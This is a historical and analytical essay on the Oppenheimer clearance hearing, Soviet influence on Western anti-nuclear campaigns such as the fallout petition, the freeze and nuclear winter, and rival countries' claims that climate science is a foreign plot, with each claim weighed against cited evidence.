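On 23 December the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent Oppenheimer a formal list of charges. Most concerned his associations before and during the war, but the last paragraph was about the hydrogen bomb. In that letter, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (1953), Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had reportedly opposed the weapon on moral grounds and as politically undesirable, and had claimed that it was not feasible and that staff and facilities were lacking. Nichols also alleged that Oppenheimer had continued to oppose the bomb after Truman's decision, persuaded other scientists not to work on it, and had the advisory committee's reports distributed at Los Alamos to turn senior staff against it.

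Nichols wrote that the allegations as a whole raised questions about Oppenheimer's truthfulness, conduct "and even your loyalty", but he did not repeat the accusation that Moscow had directed any of this. He also treated Oppenheimer's doubts about feasibility as conflicting with the committee's forecast of a better than even chance. The two were compatible, because the committee had predicted that a determined effort would probably find a workable design, which the committee did not yet have.

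The strongest charge concerned Oppenheimer's handling of a Soviet request for information, and was unrelated to the hydrogen bomb. In late 1942 or early 1943, a Soviet consular official in San Francisco wanted information about secret research at Berkeley. An intermediary passed the request to Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French and a close friend of Oppenheimer. When Chevalier raised it, Oppenheimer flatly refused. But he waited months to report the approach, and in August 1943 he gave an army security officer, Colonel Boris Pash, an invented story of three approaches. He withheld Chevalier's name until Groves ordered him to give it that December.

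Oppenheimer later said that he had lied to protect his friend Chevalier. He admitted under oath that his refusal to name Chevalier had impeded the government's investigation of espionage. He had also given money regularly to Communist causes until 1942, and his wife, brother and former fiancée had all been party members. In December 1953, while still a government consultant, he visited Chevalier in Paris. An official could reasonably ask whether he should keep his clearance. But the AEC had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947.

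The AEC gave Oppenheimer a choice between ending his consultancy quietly and contesting the charges. In *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* (1954), he wrote that he did not want to advise people who did not need his advice, but could not accept the suggestion that he was unfit for public service.

### The hearing

A three-man board met in Washington from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Its chairman was Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the army, and the other members were Thomas Morgan, a businessman, and Ward Evans, a chemist. Strauss, who now chaired the AEC, had considered how they would vote when he chose them. The board spent a week before the hearing studying the FBI's files with the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, while Oppenheimer's lawyers were kept out. The FBI also tapped the telephones of Oppenheimer and his lawyers, and Strauss used what it overheard to advise Robb,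 according to the online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

Robb exposed real weaknesses in Oppenheimer's account. Oppenheimer maintained that in 1949 he had opposed only a crash programme. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported that when Robb read him the line in the majority annex that a super bomb should never be produced, Oppenheimer conceded that the annex opposed the programme itself. Oppenheimer had also described the advisers as surprisingly unanimous. Robb then produced a letter from Glenn Seaborg, the member who had missed the meeting. Seaborg wrote that he deplored the prospect of the country pursuing the bomb but could not conclude that it should hold back.

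Robb also showed that Oppenheimer had urged prompt and vigorous research on fusion weapons in 1944. Oppenheimer answered that by October 1949 he was clearly saying very different things. This change hardly supports Borden's theory, because Oppenheimer's closest Communist ties dated from before 1943. If those ties explained his views on the bomb, one would expect him to have opposed it in 1944 as well.

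Borden testified that he stood by his letter. Oppenheimer's lawyers declined to question him, arguing that he had offered conclusions and no evidence. Gray agreed that the board had no evidence that Oppenheimer had worked as an espionage agent. David Griggs, a geophysicist who had advised the Air Force, testified that Oppenheimer was the only scientist he knew whose loyalty he had seriously doubted. Teller instead said that he would like to see the country's vital interests in hands that he understood better and therefore trusted more.

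### Loyal, but not enthusiastic

On 27 May all three members of the board found that Oppenheimer was a loyal citizen with an unusual ability to keep secrets. They also found that he had neither openly opposed the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision nor refused to cooperate. They rejected the charge that he had urged other scientists to stay away. The AEC itself had ordered the distribution of reports at Los Alamos. Yet Gray and Morgan voted against restoring his clearance.

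One of the majority's four reasons was Oppenheimer's "disturbing" conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme. They believed that if he had given it "enthusiastic support", a concerted effort would have begun earlier, and that "whatever the motivation", the security of the United States had suffered. Borden had claimed that Moscow was behind Oppenheimer's advice. The majority no longer suspected this, but still held the supposed harm from the advice against him.

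The majority also had little basis for judging that result. The board said it had not tried to assess anyone's technical judgement, but a faster start on a design that did not work would have produced a bomb sooner only if it had led Ulam and Teller to their idea sooner. Seven weeks before the board's report, McCarthy alleged on television that traitors might have delayed the bomb by eighteen months, and Eisenhower then told reporters there had been no delay.

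Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a later board might judge him on his enthusiasm for an official programme. Gray and Morgan had already tried to answer this objection. They wrote that no man should be tried for expressing his opinions, but they thought Oppenheimer had gone beyond scientific advice and used his prestige to sway military policy. The distinction is fair, but the 1949 committee had made its moral and strategic arguments openly, in a report to the agency it advised.

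Evans dissented. He had seemed the most hostile of the three during the hearing, but he concluded that Oppenheimer had not hindered the bomb and was less of a risk than when the AEC cleared him in 1947. He predicted that the decision would be a "black mark" on the country.

### The AEC changes the grounds

The five AEC commissioners made the final decision. In his recommendation to them on 12 June, Nichols dropped the allegations about the hydrogen bomb and put new weight on Oppenheimer's truthfulness. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no chance to reply. On 29 June, the day before his contract as a consultant was due to expire, the commissioners voted four to one to deny him clearance.

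The majority opinion of the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) rested on "fundamental defects" of character and on Communist associations. The first of the six falsehoods or contradictions it listed was the Chevalier story. Either Oppenheimer had lied to Pash in 1943, which was a crime, or he had lied to the board in 1954, which was perjury. The majority wrote that Oppenheimer had been entitled to his opinion in the 1949 hydrogen bomb debate and that nobody had attached importance to it. This is hard to reconcile with the Gray Board's report, which had made his conduct over the bomb one of its deciding reasons.

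Thomas Murray, who voted with the majority, went further in a separate opinion, insisting that the government could not command a citizen's enthusiasm and that sincere moral opposition need not make anyone a security risk. But he was also the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal, citing Oppenheimer's conduct towards the security system.

Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, voted to restore the clearance. He called the lie about Chevalier inexcusable, but pointed out that it was eleven years old and that Oppenheimer had done nothing similar since. Smyth (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, found that the other examples were weak and that some relied on a garbled transcript. Seaborg, for instance, had raised no objection when the advisers reviewed their position in December 1949, and Oppenheimer had left Seaborg's letter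 in the files he handed to the AEC. Smyth thought the only question was whether Oppenheimer would reveal secrets. The government had watched his movements and read his mail for much of eleven years without finding that he ever had.

Smyth's test suits the purpose of a clearance better than the majority's. The majority still had a case, because an official who misleads investigators about an espionage attempt damages the system that protects secrets. But if that was the real ground, the AEC could have acted on it in 1947 and had no need to include a policy disagreement in the charges.

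In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and made the proceeding unfair. *Biden admin says U.S. wrongly revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954* (Whitcomb, 2022) reports that she also concluded the AEC's motives had been political. Her order did not reconsider the merits of the case, so it did not rule on the Chevalier lie or the hydrogen bomb. *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* notes that almost all historians now agree that Oppenheimer had nothing to do with espionage.

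### Was the advice sound?

Even a loyal adviser can give bad advice. The 1949 committee was right that the design then known might not work, and right to forecast a bomb within five years, since the first American test came after three. But the majority was too complacent about the Soviet Union, where physicists had been working on fusion weapons since 1948. On 12 August 1953, less than four years after the committee met, they tested a bomb of about 400 kilotons that got part of its energy from fusion. On 22 November 1955 they tested one that used radiation compression, as the American bomb did, and whose power they could scale up in the same way.

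The danger of holding back depends on how long the United States would have trailed. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared what happened with what might have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet programme kept to its real dates and the United States started in earnest only after the Soviet test of August 1953. York estimated that the two countries would then have had the full hydrogen bomb at roughly the same time, and he judged the committee's opposition basically correct.

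The dates broadly support him. The American hydrogen bomb test of November 1952 came thirty-three months after Truman's announcement. If the United States had waited until the Soviet test of August 1953 to begin and had taken just as long, it would have tested in May 1956, six months after the second Soviet test. During such a gap it would still have had more than a thousand atomic bombs. These could have included the 500-kiloton pure fission weapon it tested in November 1952, which was more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953.

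York's estimate assumes that the Americans would have found the Ulam-Teller design about as quickly after a late start. They found it in 1951 after a year of intensive work, and a smaller or later effort might have taken longer. But the Soviets might also have moved more slowly without an American programme to match.

The committee's hope that restraint would set an example looks weaker. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. If he was right, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would not have stopped the Soviet bomb, though by York's estimate the United States could safely have offered it.

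## How much of the Western alarm about nuclear weapons was Soviet work?

William Borden had no evidence of an order or payment to support his theory that Moscow directed Oppenheimer's advice. Officials who blamed Moscow for later warnings about radioactive fallout, the arms race and nuclear winter had more evidence, because the Soviet Union did run influence operations on all three subjects. It spread the warnings widely and paid for some of the campaigning. Investigators found no good evidence that it had invented any of the warnings, and their findings about Soviet involvement did not establish whether the warnings were true.

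### The World Peace Council and its money

A front organisation presents itself as independent while a government or party controls it. Delegates to a congress in Warsaw founded the largest Soviet front in this field, the World Peace Council, in November 1950. Soviet backing did not always help the cause. *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement* lists bad relations between communist-aligned and independent groups as one of the reasons the early movement against the bomb declined.

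Moscow gave its international fronts more than $63 million in 1979, including $50 million for the World Peace Council, according to a February 1980 congressional report cited in the Heritage Foundation's *At the U.N., Soviet Fronts Pose As Nongovernmental Organizations*. An article quoted in Hoaxlines' *Russia has a history of co-opting anti-war movements* attributes the $63 million figure to the CIA, but dates the spending to 1980 and says only that "over half" went to the Council. The earlier year is more likely, since a report from February 1980 could not have covered 1980's spending.

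Much of the known activity consisted of meetings. The Bukovsky Archive's *CPSU and Peace Propaganda* lists Soviet Communist Party decisions, including one from November 1979 on transport for 400 foreign delegates. Peace Magazine's *Following the Money Trail at the World Peace Council* describes colourful events that produced little beyond statements of solidarity. The subsidies prove that Moscow sponsored the Council, but they are a poor measure of its influence on others.

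### Fallout and Linus Pauling's petition

In May 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, met two other scientists, Barry Commoner and Edward Condon, in St Louis. Together they drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, which spread radioactive fallout when carried out in the open air, and Pauling began collecting colleagues' signatures. In June President Eisenhower told reporters that some scientists in the debate seemed to be outside their own fields, and that it looked almost like an organised affair. Two weeks later he explained that he had not meant a wicked organisation.

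In January 1958, Pauling gave the United Nations a petition with 9,235 signatures, including those of 37 Nobel laureates. Scientists in socialist countries had supplied 3,769 of them, or about two in five. Few of these scientists could have signed without their governments' tolerance, so communist states probably helped the petition. But more than 5,000 signatures remain without theirs. The total eventually reached 11,021 signers, only a little over 200 of them from the Soviet Union, according to Time.

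In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee summoned Pauling to testify on communist participation in "a propaganda campaign against nuclear testing", as The Press' *Inquiry Subpoenas Pauling* (1960) reported. *The Case of Dr. Pauling*, a defence of the inquiry, maintained that the senators wanted to know whether communists had played a substantial part in organising the petition and whether they had used it as propaganda for Soviet foreign policy. It maintained that the senators were not investigating Pauling's views, and accepted that the great majority of signers had acted in good faith.

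Pauling answered questions about himself but refused to name the people who had helped him gather signatures. The senators considered holding him in contempt but did not. Their report of March 1961 accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and alleged that communists had exploited the petition, according to The Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961). The number of Eastern European signatures makes it plausible that communists amplified the petition, but that does not show they organised it, and Pauling had started it himself. As for bias, Pauling appealed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to stop nuclear testing when the Soviet Union resumed it later that year.

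The senators had a better argument against the test ban Pauling wanted. Time pointed out that the petition did not mention inspection. A ban that nobody could check would have favoured whichever side was more willing to cheat, and a closed society could hide a test more easily than an open one. Someone could make this argument and still accept everything Pauling said about fallout.

Evidence about fallout was available from people with no reason to help Moscow. The Atomic Energy Commission had been measuring strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in human bone since the mid-1950s. The body treats strontium much like calcium, so strontium-90 that falls on pasture passes through cows' milk into children's bones and teeth. Late in 1958 a citizens' group in St Louis, working with local university scientists, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. The mineral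 in these teeth forms before and soon after birth, so a tooth lost at seven records exposure in infancy. The baby tooth survey collected roughly 300,000 teeth. Children born in 1963, after the heaviest testing, had about fifty times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

Commoner helped found the survey and draft the petition, so a suspicious official might have discounted the survey. But others could test the teeth, and the government's own bone samples also contained strontium-90.

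The survey measured exposure but could not show how many children would become ill. Pauling had claimed without qualification that continued testing would increase the number of seriously defective children in future generations. Time called the genetic effects "a wide-open scientific question". Studies of children whose parents survived the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have since found no clear increase in inherited defects, although radiation does cause them in animals. The evidence for a cancer risk is stronger, and American government scientists later estimated that fallout would cause thousands of additional cancer deaths in the United States. Pauling was right that the tests were contaminating children and endangering health, but he was too certain about heredity. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, and strontium-90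 in children's teeth then declined.

### Reagan and the nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign grew out of a proposal that the American defence analyst Randall Forsberg presented in 1979 at the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a pacifist and environmentalist organisation. According to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*, she called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons immediately and together. In November 1982 nearly 11 million Americans voted for freeze resolutions.

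Earlier that autumn, President Ronald Reagan had said that people who wanted to weaken America had inspired the freeze movement. On 11 November a reporter asked him for evidence of foreign involvement. He replied that the Soviet Union saw an advantage in a freeze because it was ahead, and that most supporters were sincere. He then said there was no question about foreign agents "sent to help instigate and help create" the movement. In the same answer, he had gone from saying that a freeze would benefit the Soviet Union to coming close to saying that foreign agents had started the movement.

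The next day Reagan's spokesman, Larry Speakes, offered a reading list of government reports and magazine articles. According to a summary of that evening's television news, among the White House papers in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), a reporter had checked several of the government documents and found that they did not mention the American freeze movement. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who sat on the Senate's intelligence committee, said that the intelligence agencies had never made "the least suggestion" that Soviet influence was behind the movement.

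In his *Reader's Digest* article *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, Barron wrote that most people in the movement were patriotic but that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had penetrated and manipulated it. Specifically, he claimed that the KGB had helped start the American campaign, because two Soviet guests attended its planning conference in Washington in March 1981. One was Yuri Kapralov, an embassy official whom Barron identified as a KGB officer on the word of intelligence services that he would not name. The organisers replied that they had invited the Soviet speakers for information and that everyone knew who they were. Even if Barron was right about Kapralov, Forsberg had made her proposal two years before the conference.

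The best evidence for Soviet involvement came from the FBI. In July 1982 Edward O'Malley, its head of counterintelligence, testified in secret to the House Intelligence Committee, which published most of the hearings later that year. He said that the KGB secretly passed money to the Communist Party of the United States, and that in 1979 the party assigned two longtime members to set up the US Peace Council, an affiliate of the World Peace Council. According to O'Malley, the council then helped plan a disarmament rally in New York on 12 June 1982. He also testified that KGB officers had asked their contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets.

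About 500,000 people came to the rally, and O'Malley said he "would not attribute the large turnout" to the communist groups. Edward Boland, the Democrat who chaired the committee, concluded that the hearings had provided "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage or manipulate the nuclear freeze movement".

A *Wall Street Journal* editorial, preserved in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983), argued that Boland had answered an accusation nobody was making. It accepted that the movement would have existed without the communists, but complained that they had steered the protest away from the Soviet Union and towards Washington. FBI testimony supported part of this, since the US Peace Council had reportedly tried to do so. The editorial also cited the lack of banners against the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. That is weaker evidence, because Americans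 who want to change policy have an obvious reason to address their own government.

Reagan, however, had said that foreign agents helped to create the movement. In January 1983 Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff defended a smaller claim, writing that the hearings supported the president's "careful and limited statement that there is influence".

In March 1983 the FBI completed a 29-page report that Boland had requested. The FBI found that the Soviet Union had increased its efforts to exploit the peace movement, and that the US Peace Council had played an important role in planning the June rally. But it did not believe that the Soviets had "achieved a dominant role" or that they "directly control or manipulate the movement". According to Time's *The KGB*, O'Malley had said, slightly more loosely, that the KGB had not manipulated the American movement "significantly".

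The White House also had evidence that the movement's success had surprised Moscow. Twelve days after Reagan's press conference, the government service that monitored foreign broadcasts reported that Soviet commentators had seemed surprised that spring by the strength of the American freeze movement. Soviet leaders had praised the movement in general terms but avoided its specific proposals. The service used only public statements, so it could not rule out a secret operation, but one would not expect Soviet commentators to be surprised by a movement Moscow had created.

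### The missile protests in Europe

Soviet sponsorship went further in Western Europe, where NATO planned to station new American Pershing II and cruise missiles from late 1983. Denmark expelled a KGB officer in 1981 for financing activists there. The State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983) describes how Switzerland expelled a correspondent of the Soviet news agency Novosti for funding and guiding peace groups. A CIA paper estimated that the US government would have to spend over $100 million to duplicate one such Soviet campaign, but this does not mean that protesters received that amount.

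American intelligence analysts disagreed about how much Soviet efforts had achieved. In an estimate released by the CIA, dissenters said Soviet coordination gave the European movement "much of its impetus and anti-US coloration". They thought the movement's support came mainly from small left-wing groups and that the rest of the estimate overstated how widespread it was. Many Europeans opposed the missiles for their own reasons, so the dissenters are more convincing about how communist parties brought groups together than about why people were afraid.

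### Was the freeze movement right?

The freeze was mainly a demand, but it rested on a warning that the arms race was making nuclear war more likely. Events in 1983 gave that warning some support. In September a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported American missile launches, and in November a NATO exercise alarmed parts of the Soviet military. A 1990 review for the US president concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

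Whether a freeze was the right response is harder to judge. It would have stopped NATO's missiles while leaving the Soviet Union with the comparable SS-20s it had already deployed, so Reagan's claim that it would benefit the Soviet Union had substance, at least in Europe. NATO went ahead with its missiles, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their weapons of this class. Supporters of deployment can reasonably argue that a freeze in 1982 would have removed Moscow's reason to bargain, though freeze supporters can reply that both countries ran serious risks before the agreement.

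### Did the KGB invent nuclear winter?

In December 1983 the journal *Science* published a paper by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known as TTAPS from their initials. They argued that a nuclear war would set cities on fire, and that the smoke would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes soot out of the air, and block sunlight for months. In their main scenario, temperatures in the interior of the northern continents fell far below freezing even in summer. The science writer Matt Ridley recalls that a companion paper did not rule out human extinction.

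Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, later claimed that the KGB created the myth of nuclear winter. In Pete Earley's book *Comrade J*, he said the KGB ordered a frightening report from the Soviet Academy of Sciences to keep Pershing missiles out of Europe. Soviet scientists supposedly pretended to have modelled how much debris a nuclear attack on Germany would throw into the air. Tretyakov had not worked on the operation and, according to Ridley, relied on what colleagues told him and on his research at the Russian spy school.

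The dates are a problem for this account. The idea that smoke from a nuclear war would darken the sky reached a wide scientific audience in 1982, in an article in the Swedish journal *Ambio* by Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist working in West Germany, and the American John Birks. A US intelligence assessment of December 1984 found that Soviet research on nuclear winter began only in 1983 and derived "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models". *Higher Education and National Security* (2011), an anonymous blog post, quotes this passage. The post is hostile to Tretyakov but compares his claims with the documents in some detail.

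Vitalii Tsygichko, a retired Soviet military analyst, told an American interviewer that Soviet military scientists had studied the climatic effects of nuclear war in the early 1970s. He said the authorities had classified or ignored this work. If so, they were not using it to frighten the West.

An FBI paper of 2011 repeated Tretyakov's story and added that the KGB had the report published in a Swedish journal. The blog post points out that Earley's book says the KGB did not publish it in a scientific journal. The FBI may have confused the alleged Soviet report with the article by Crutzen and Birks. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin’s pipe dream* repeats the claim that the theory was part of a KGB operation, and warns that Russia planned a new campaign in 2025 to spread fear of nuclear winter. Russia could have planned that campaign even if the claim about the KGB is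 wrong, and the Estonian report supports that claim only if the agency has evidence of its own.

Good evidence shows that Moscow amplified the theory of nuclear winter. Soviet spokesmen told foreign audiences that their scientists had confirmed it independently, but those scientists had put the worst-case Western figures for smoke into their own climate model. Western researchers who heard this claim might have counted the same evidence twice. Soviet propaganda could therefore have distorted the scientific debate even if it did not invent the theory.

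Tretyakov also said that nobody in Moscow ever believed in nuclear winter. The 1984 assessment, released as the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, does not go that far. It states that senior leaders knew about the research and that the foreign minister had reportedly been briefed on it, but that the evidence had not yet convinced them enough to change their weapons policy. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act against the arms race, though he had an interest in remembering it that way. According to a note in the copy of the assessment held by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, the analysts made no judgement on whether the theory was scientifically valid.

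### What newer climate models show

The simple TTAPS model calculated temperatures at different heights in the atmosphere but left out winds and the moderating effect of the oceans. More detailed models in the later 1980s produced milder cooling. Sagan's reputation also suffered in 1991, when he warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate across much of Asia. Most of the smoke stayed too low to do this, and the effects were regional.

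In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov re-examined nuclear winter with a modern climate model that included the oceans. They assumed that a full-scale war would put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere, and found that the average global temperature would fall by about 7 to 8 °C and that the cooling would last for years. Stenchikov had worked on the Soviet simulations of 1983. Anyone who doubts the result for that reason can check it, because the team used an American model and stated its assumptions.

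In 2018, physicists at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the stratosphere than Robock's group had estimated. Robock's group answered that the Los Alamos team had chosen an area with too little to burn.

The two groups disagree mainly about the fires. The critical unknowns are how much material would burn and how much smoke would rise to the stratosphere, according to the American research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL (2023). Depending on the answers, a given war might cause a severe nuclear winter, a moderate one or a barely perceptible change. The laboratory says even a moderate one could have profound consequences worldwide. An expert committee that recently reviewed the research found too many uncertainties to determine the effects of particular nuclear wars, according to the Arms Control Association's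 *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. The committee called for sustained funding and for scientists to work together using several linked computer models.

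## Why has climate science been called a foreign plot in countries that are rivals of each other?

People have called climate science a Chinese, Western or British plot, depending largely on where they lived, but they were all attacking the same finding, that carbon dioxide and other gases from human activity are warming the planet. By contrast, people who called nuclear winter a plot blamed Moscow.

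### China, the West or Britain

On 6 November 2012 Donald Trump, then a businessman, wrote on Twitter that the concept of global warming was "created by and for the Chinese" to make American manufacturing uncompetitive, according to Jacobson (2016), in *Yes, Donald Trump did call climate change a Chinese hoax*. The post claimed both that China had invented the idea and that China benefited from it. In January 2016 Trump told a television programme that he had been joking, PolitiFact reports, but he insisted that climate policy was for China's benefit. That September he denied in a presidential debate that he had ever blamed China. *Donald Trump Did, in Fact, Blame China for Inventing Climate Change* (Chan, 2016) set the denial beside the original post. By June 2017, when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he had dropped the claim that China invented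 global warming but still argued that other countries benefited, saying the agreement gave them a financial advantage.

In China, Gou Hongyang had already made the opposite accusation. His book *Low-Carbon Plot* (2010) said Western governments and companies had concocted the theory of man-made warming to protect their way of life at the expense of poorer countries. Government-approved bookshops stocked it, according to South China Morning Post's *Chop and change*. Annie Lab (2023), a fact-checking project, describes two more Chinese books that presented climate change as a Western weapon against China's rise. Gou rejected the science, but *Green Politics in China* finds that Chinese sceptics of this period mostly accepted it and doubted the motives behind carbon-cutting schemes.

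Officials made a narrower accusation. After the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, an internal paper for China's environment ministry accused rich nations of a "conspiracy to divide the developing world". The Guardian's *Document reveals Chinese conspiracy fears* (2010) quotes a reply from Mark Lynas, a climate adviser to the Maldives, who called such talk a bullying tactic to stop other developing countries from demanding more of China. Both accusations were about how countries negotiated, not whether the planet was warming.

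In Russia, the accusations were against Britain. Andrei Illarionov, President Vladimir Putin's economic adviser, opposed the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries. After a conference in Moscow in July 2004, he accused the British government of "all-out and total war on Russia" and of using bribes, blackmail and murder threats to make Russia ratify the treaty. He gave no details and Britain denied the accusations, according to The Moscow Times' *Illarionov Attacks Britain, Vows to Bury Kyoto*. Illarionov also attacked the science behind the treaty. Peter Cox, a British climate scientist at the conference, said Illarionov had brought in well-known sceptics to discredit that science.

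### Where the measurements came from

The claim that China invented global warming to weaken America conflicts with the claim that the West invented it to weaken China. At most one can be true, and the dates rule out the first. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the earth. The American chemist Charles Keeling began measuring the gas continuously in Hawaii in 1958, when China was poor and had almost no exports to protect.

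Gou's version fits the dates better, because much of the early research was Western. But Arrhenius had no Chinese competitor to hold back, and he thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko was also predicting warming by the early 1970s, so a Western plot would have had to include him.

Anyone can also repeat the measurements. American, British and Japanese agencies each maintain a global temperature record, and the records show nearly the same warming. They share many weather stations, so they are not fully independent, but satellites and ocean instruments show warming too. The Chinese and Russian weather services publish their own results, and the Russian service reports that Russia is warming about two and a half times as fast as the world. If one government had faked the warming, its rivals could have exposed it with their own measurements.

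Some of the confirmation came from people who had hoped or expected to find otherwise. The American physicist Richard Muller doubted the temperature records and set up a project to check them, partly funded by a foundation of the oil and chemicals businessman Charles Koch. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and almost entirely caused by humans.

None of this settles how severe the damage will be or what each country should do about it. People in several rival countries can all have legitimate grievances about the second question.

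### The dispute over who should pay

Cutting emissions costs more in a country that depends on coal, oil or heavy industry, and a factory that pays for its carbon emissions may lose business to a foreign competitor that doesn't. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against joining any climate treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators could vote for it without denying that the planet was warming.

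China and India respond by pointing to past emissions. The United States has produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide released from fossil fuels and cement since the industrial revolution, while China has produced roughly 15 percent and India less than 4 percent. China now emits more than twice as much each year as the United States, but the average American still emits more than 1.5 times as much as the average Chinese person and about six times as much as the average Indian. Which country looks most responsible therefore depends on whether one counts past, present or per-person emissions, and science cannot determine which measure is fair.

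The Chinese scientist and politician Ding Zhongli used historical figures to show that countries that burned more fossil fuel had grown faster. He objected that rich countries were asking poor ones to share the burden after emitting freely for a century. According to China Business Intelligence, which is unsympathetic to him, he then deduced that the West secretly wanted to restrain developing nations. His objection about fairness is strong whether or not the West had that motive.

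Illarionov made a similar complaint, telling reporters that the treaty "discriminates against Russia", according to The Moscow Times' *Illarionov Makes His Case on Kyoto*. Oxford Climate Policy's *Illarionov's Projections* reports his claim that each percent of economic growth raised carbon dioxide emissions by 2 percent. By his reasoning, Russia would soon have to choose between growth and its Kyoto limit. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that most analysts expected Russia to gain. The treaty measured emissions against 1990 levels, and Russian industry had collapsed since then, so Russia had spare emission allowances to sell.

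The analysts were right about the limit. Between 1998 and 2008, the Russian economy nearly doubled while its carbon dioxide emissions rose by little more than a tenth. In 2012, when the treaty's first period ended, emissions were still about 30 percent below the 1990 level. Putin ratified the treaty in November 2004, four months after his adviser described it as war.

Rival countries can even unite against a climate policy if they fear its costs will fall unevenly. When the European Union tried to charge every airline flying in or out of Europe for its carbon emissions, China, the United States and Russia all objected.

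### Beijing and Washington since 2012

The Chinese books about a Western plot, and much other sceptical material, have "disappeared" from the country's media since 2012, according to Annie Lab. Xi Jinping became China's leader that year. Carbon Brief's *Nine key moments that changed China's mind about climate change* traces his interest in protecting the environment to a newspaper column he began in 2003. China also has a commercial reason to take the warnings seriously, since it now makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries. In September 2025 Xi promised to cut China's greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035.

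A day earlier Trump, in his second term, had told the United Nations that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". This time he blamed the predictions on the United Nations and others, and did not say China had invented them. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the underlying UN climate convention.

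American accusers now tend to claim that environmental groups serve Beijing. Probe International's *Green Reds* (2025) points out that Western environmental organisations have praised Xi's promises, and that China lets them operate while restricting foreign human rights groups. A group that needs Beijing's permission to work in China has a reason to be polite. But China would probably tolerate groups that praised it whether or not it directed them.

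In July 2026 State Armor, an American advocacy group, asked Congress to investigate the Environmental Law Institute, which trains judges on climate change, over alleged ties to the Chinese government (Schmad, *China-linked green group training US judges draws fresh heat*, Fox News, 2026). In September the journalist Simon August reported a further complaint to Congress that the institute was impeding American development "while China races ahead" (*‘Chinese influence’: Institute training U.S. judges on climate change may be CCP-linked*, 2026). These are allegations by campaigners, and the second is largely a claim that China benefits. That claim has more substance than it would have had in 2012, because China now earns money when other countries give up fossil fuels.

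### India's estimate of lost growth

In June 2014 the Indian press obtained a report by the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, on foreign-funded campaigns against development projects. The previous government had commissioned the report, and the bureau delivered it to the new prime minister, Narendra Modi. The report named groups including Greenpeace, Amnesty International and ActionAid, and claimed that their reports served as "tools for the strategic foreign policy interests of Western Governments", according to *India cracks down on foreign funding of NGOs and charities*.

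The bureau estimated the campaigns' negative effect on GDP growth at "2-3% per year" (quoted in Pathak, 2014, *Gujarat part of IB report on foreign funded NGOs*). Rajendran (2014), in *The Intelligence Bureau Report On NGOs And What It Says*, found no explanation of how the bureau had reached this figure. Its meaning is also unclear. If the bureau meant 2 to 3 percent of the whole economy, the loss was around $40 billion to $60 billion a year. If it meant percentage points of growth, then India, which was growing by about 5 or 6 percent a year, would have lost at least a quarter of its potential growth. Either would be an extraordinary effect for protests against particular mines, dams and power stations, and the bureau needed to show which projects had stopped, why, and what they would have produced.

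The evidence of foreign money was better, because Indian law requires groups to report it. Rajendran notes that the bureau cited these filings for some of its figures but mentioned no illegal funds. The bureau listed 127.2 million rupees (about $2 million) in foreign funds over seven years for four groups linked to a protest against a river project in Gujarat and Maharashtra. By the bureau's own breakdown, 27.4 percent of that money came from Indian donors. Those donors may have been passing on foreign grants, but the passage contains no such explanation.

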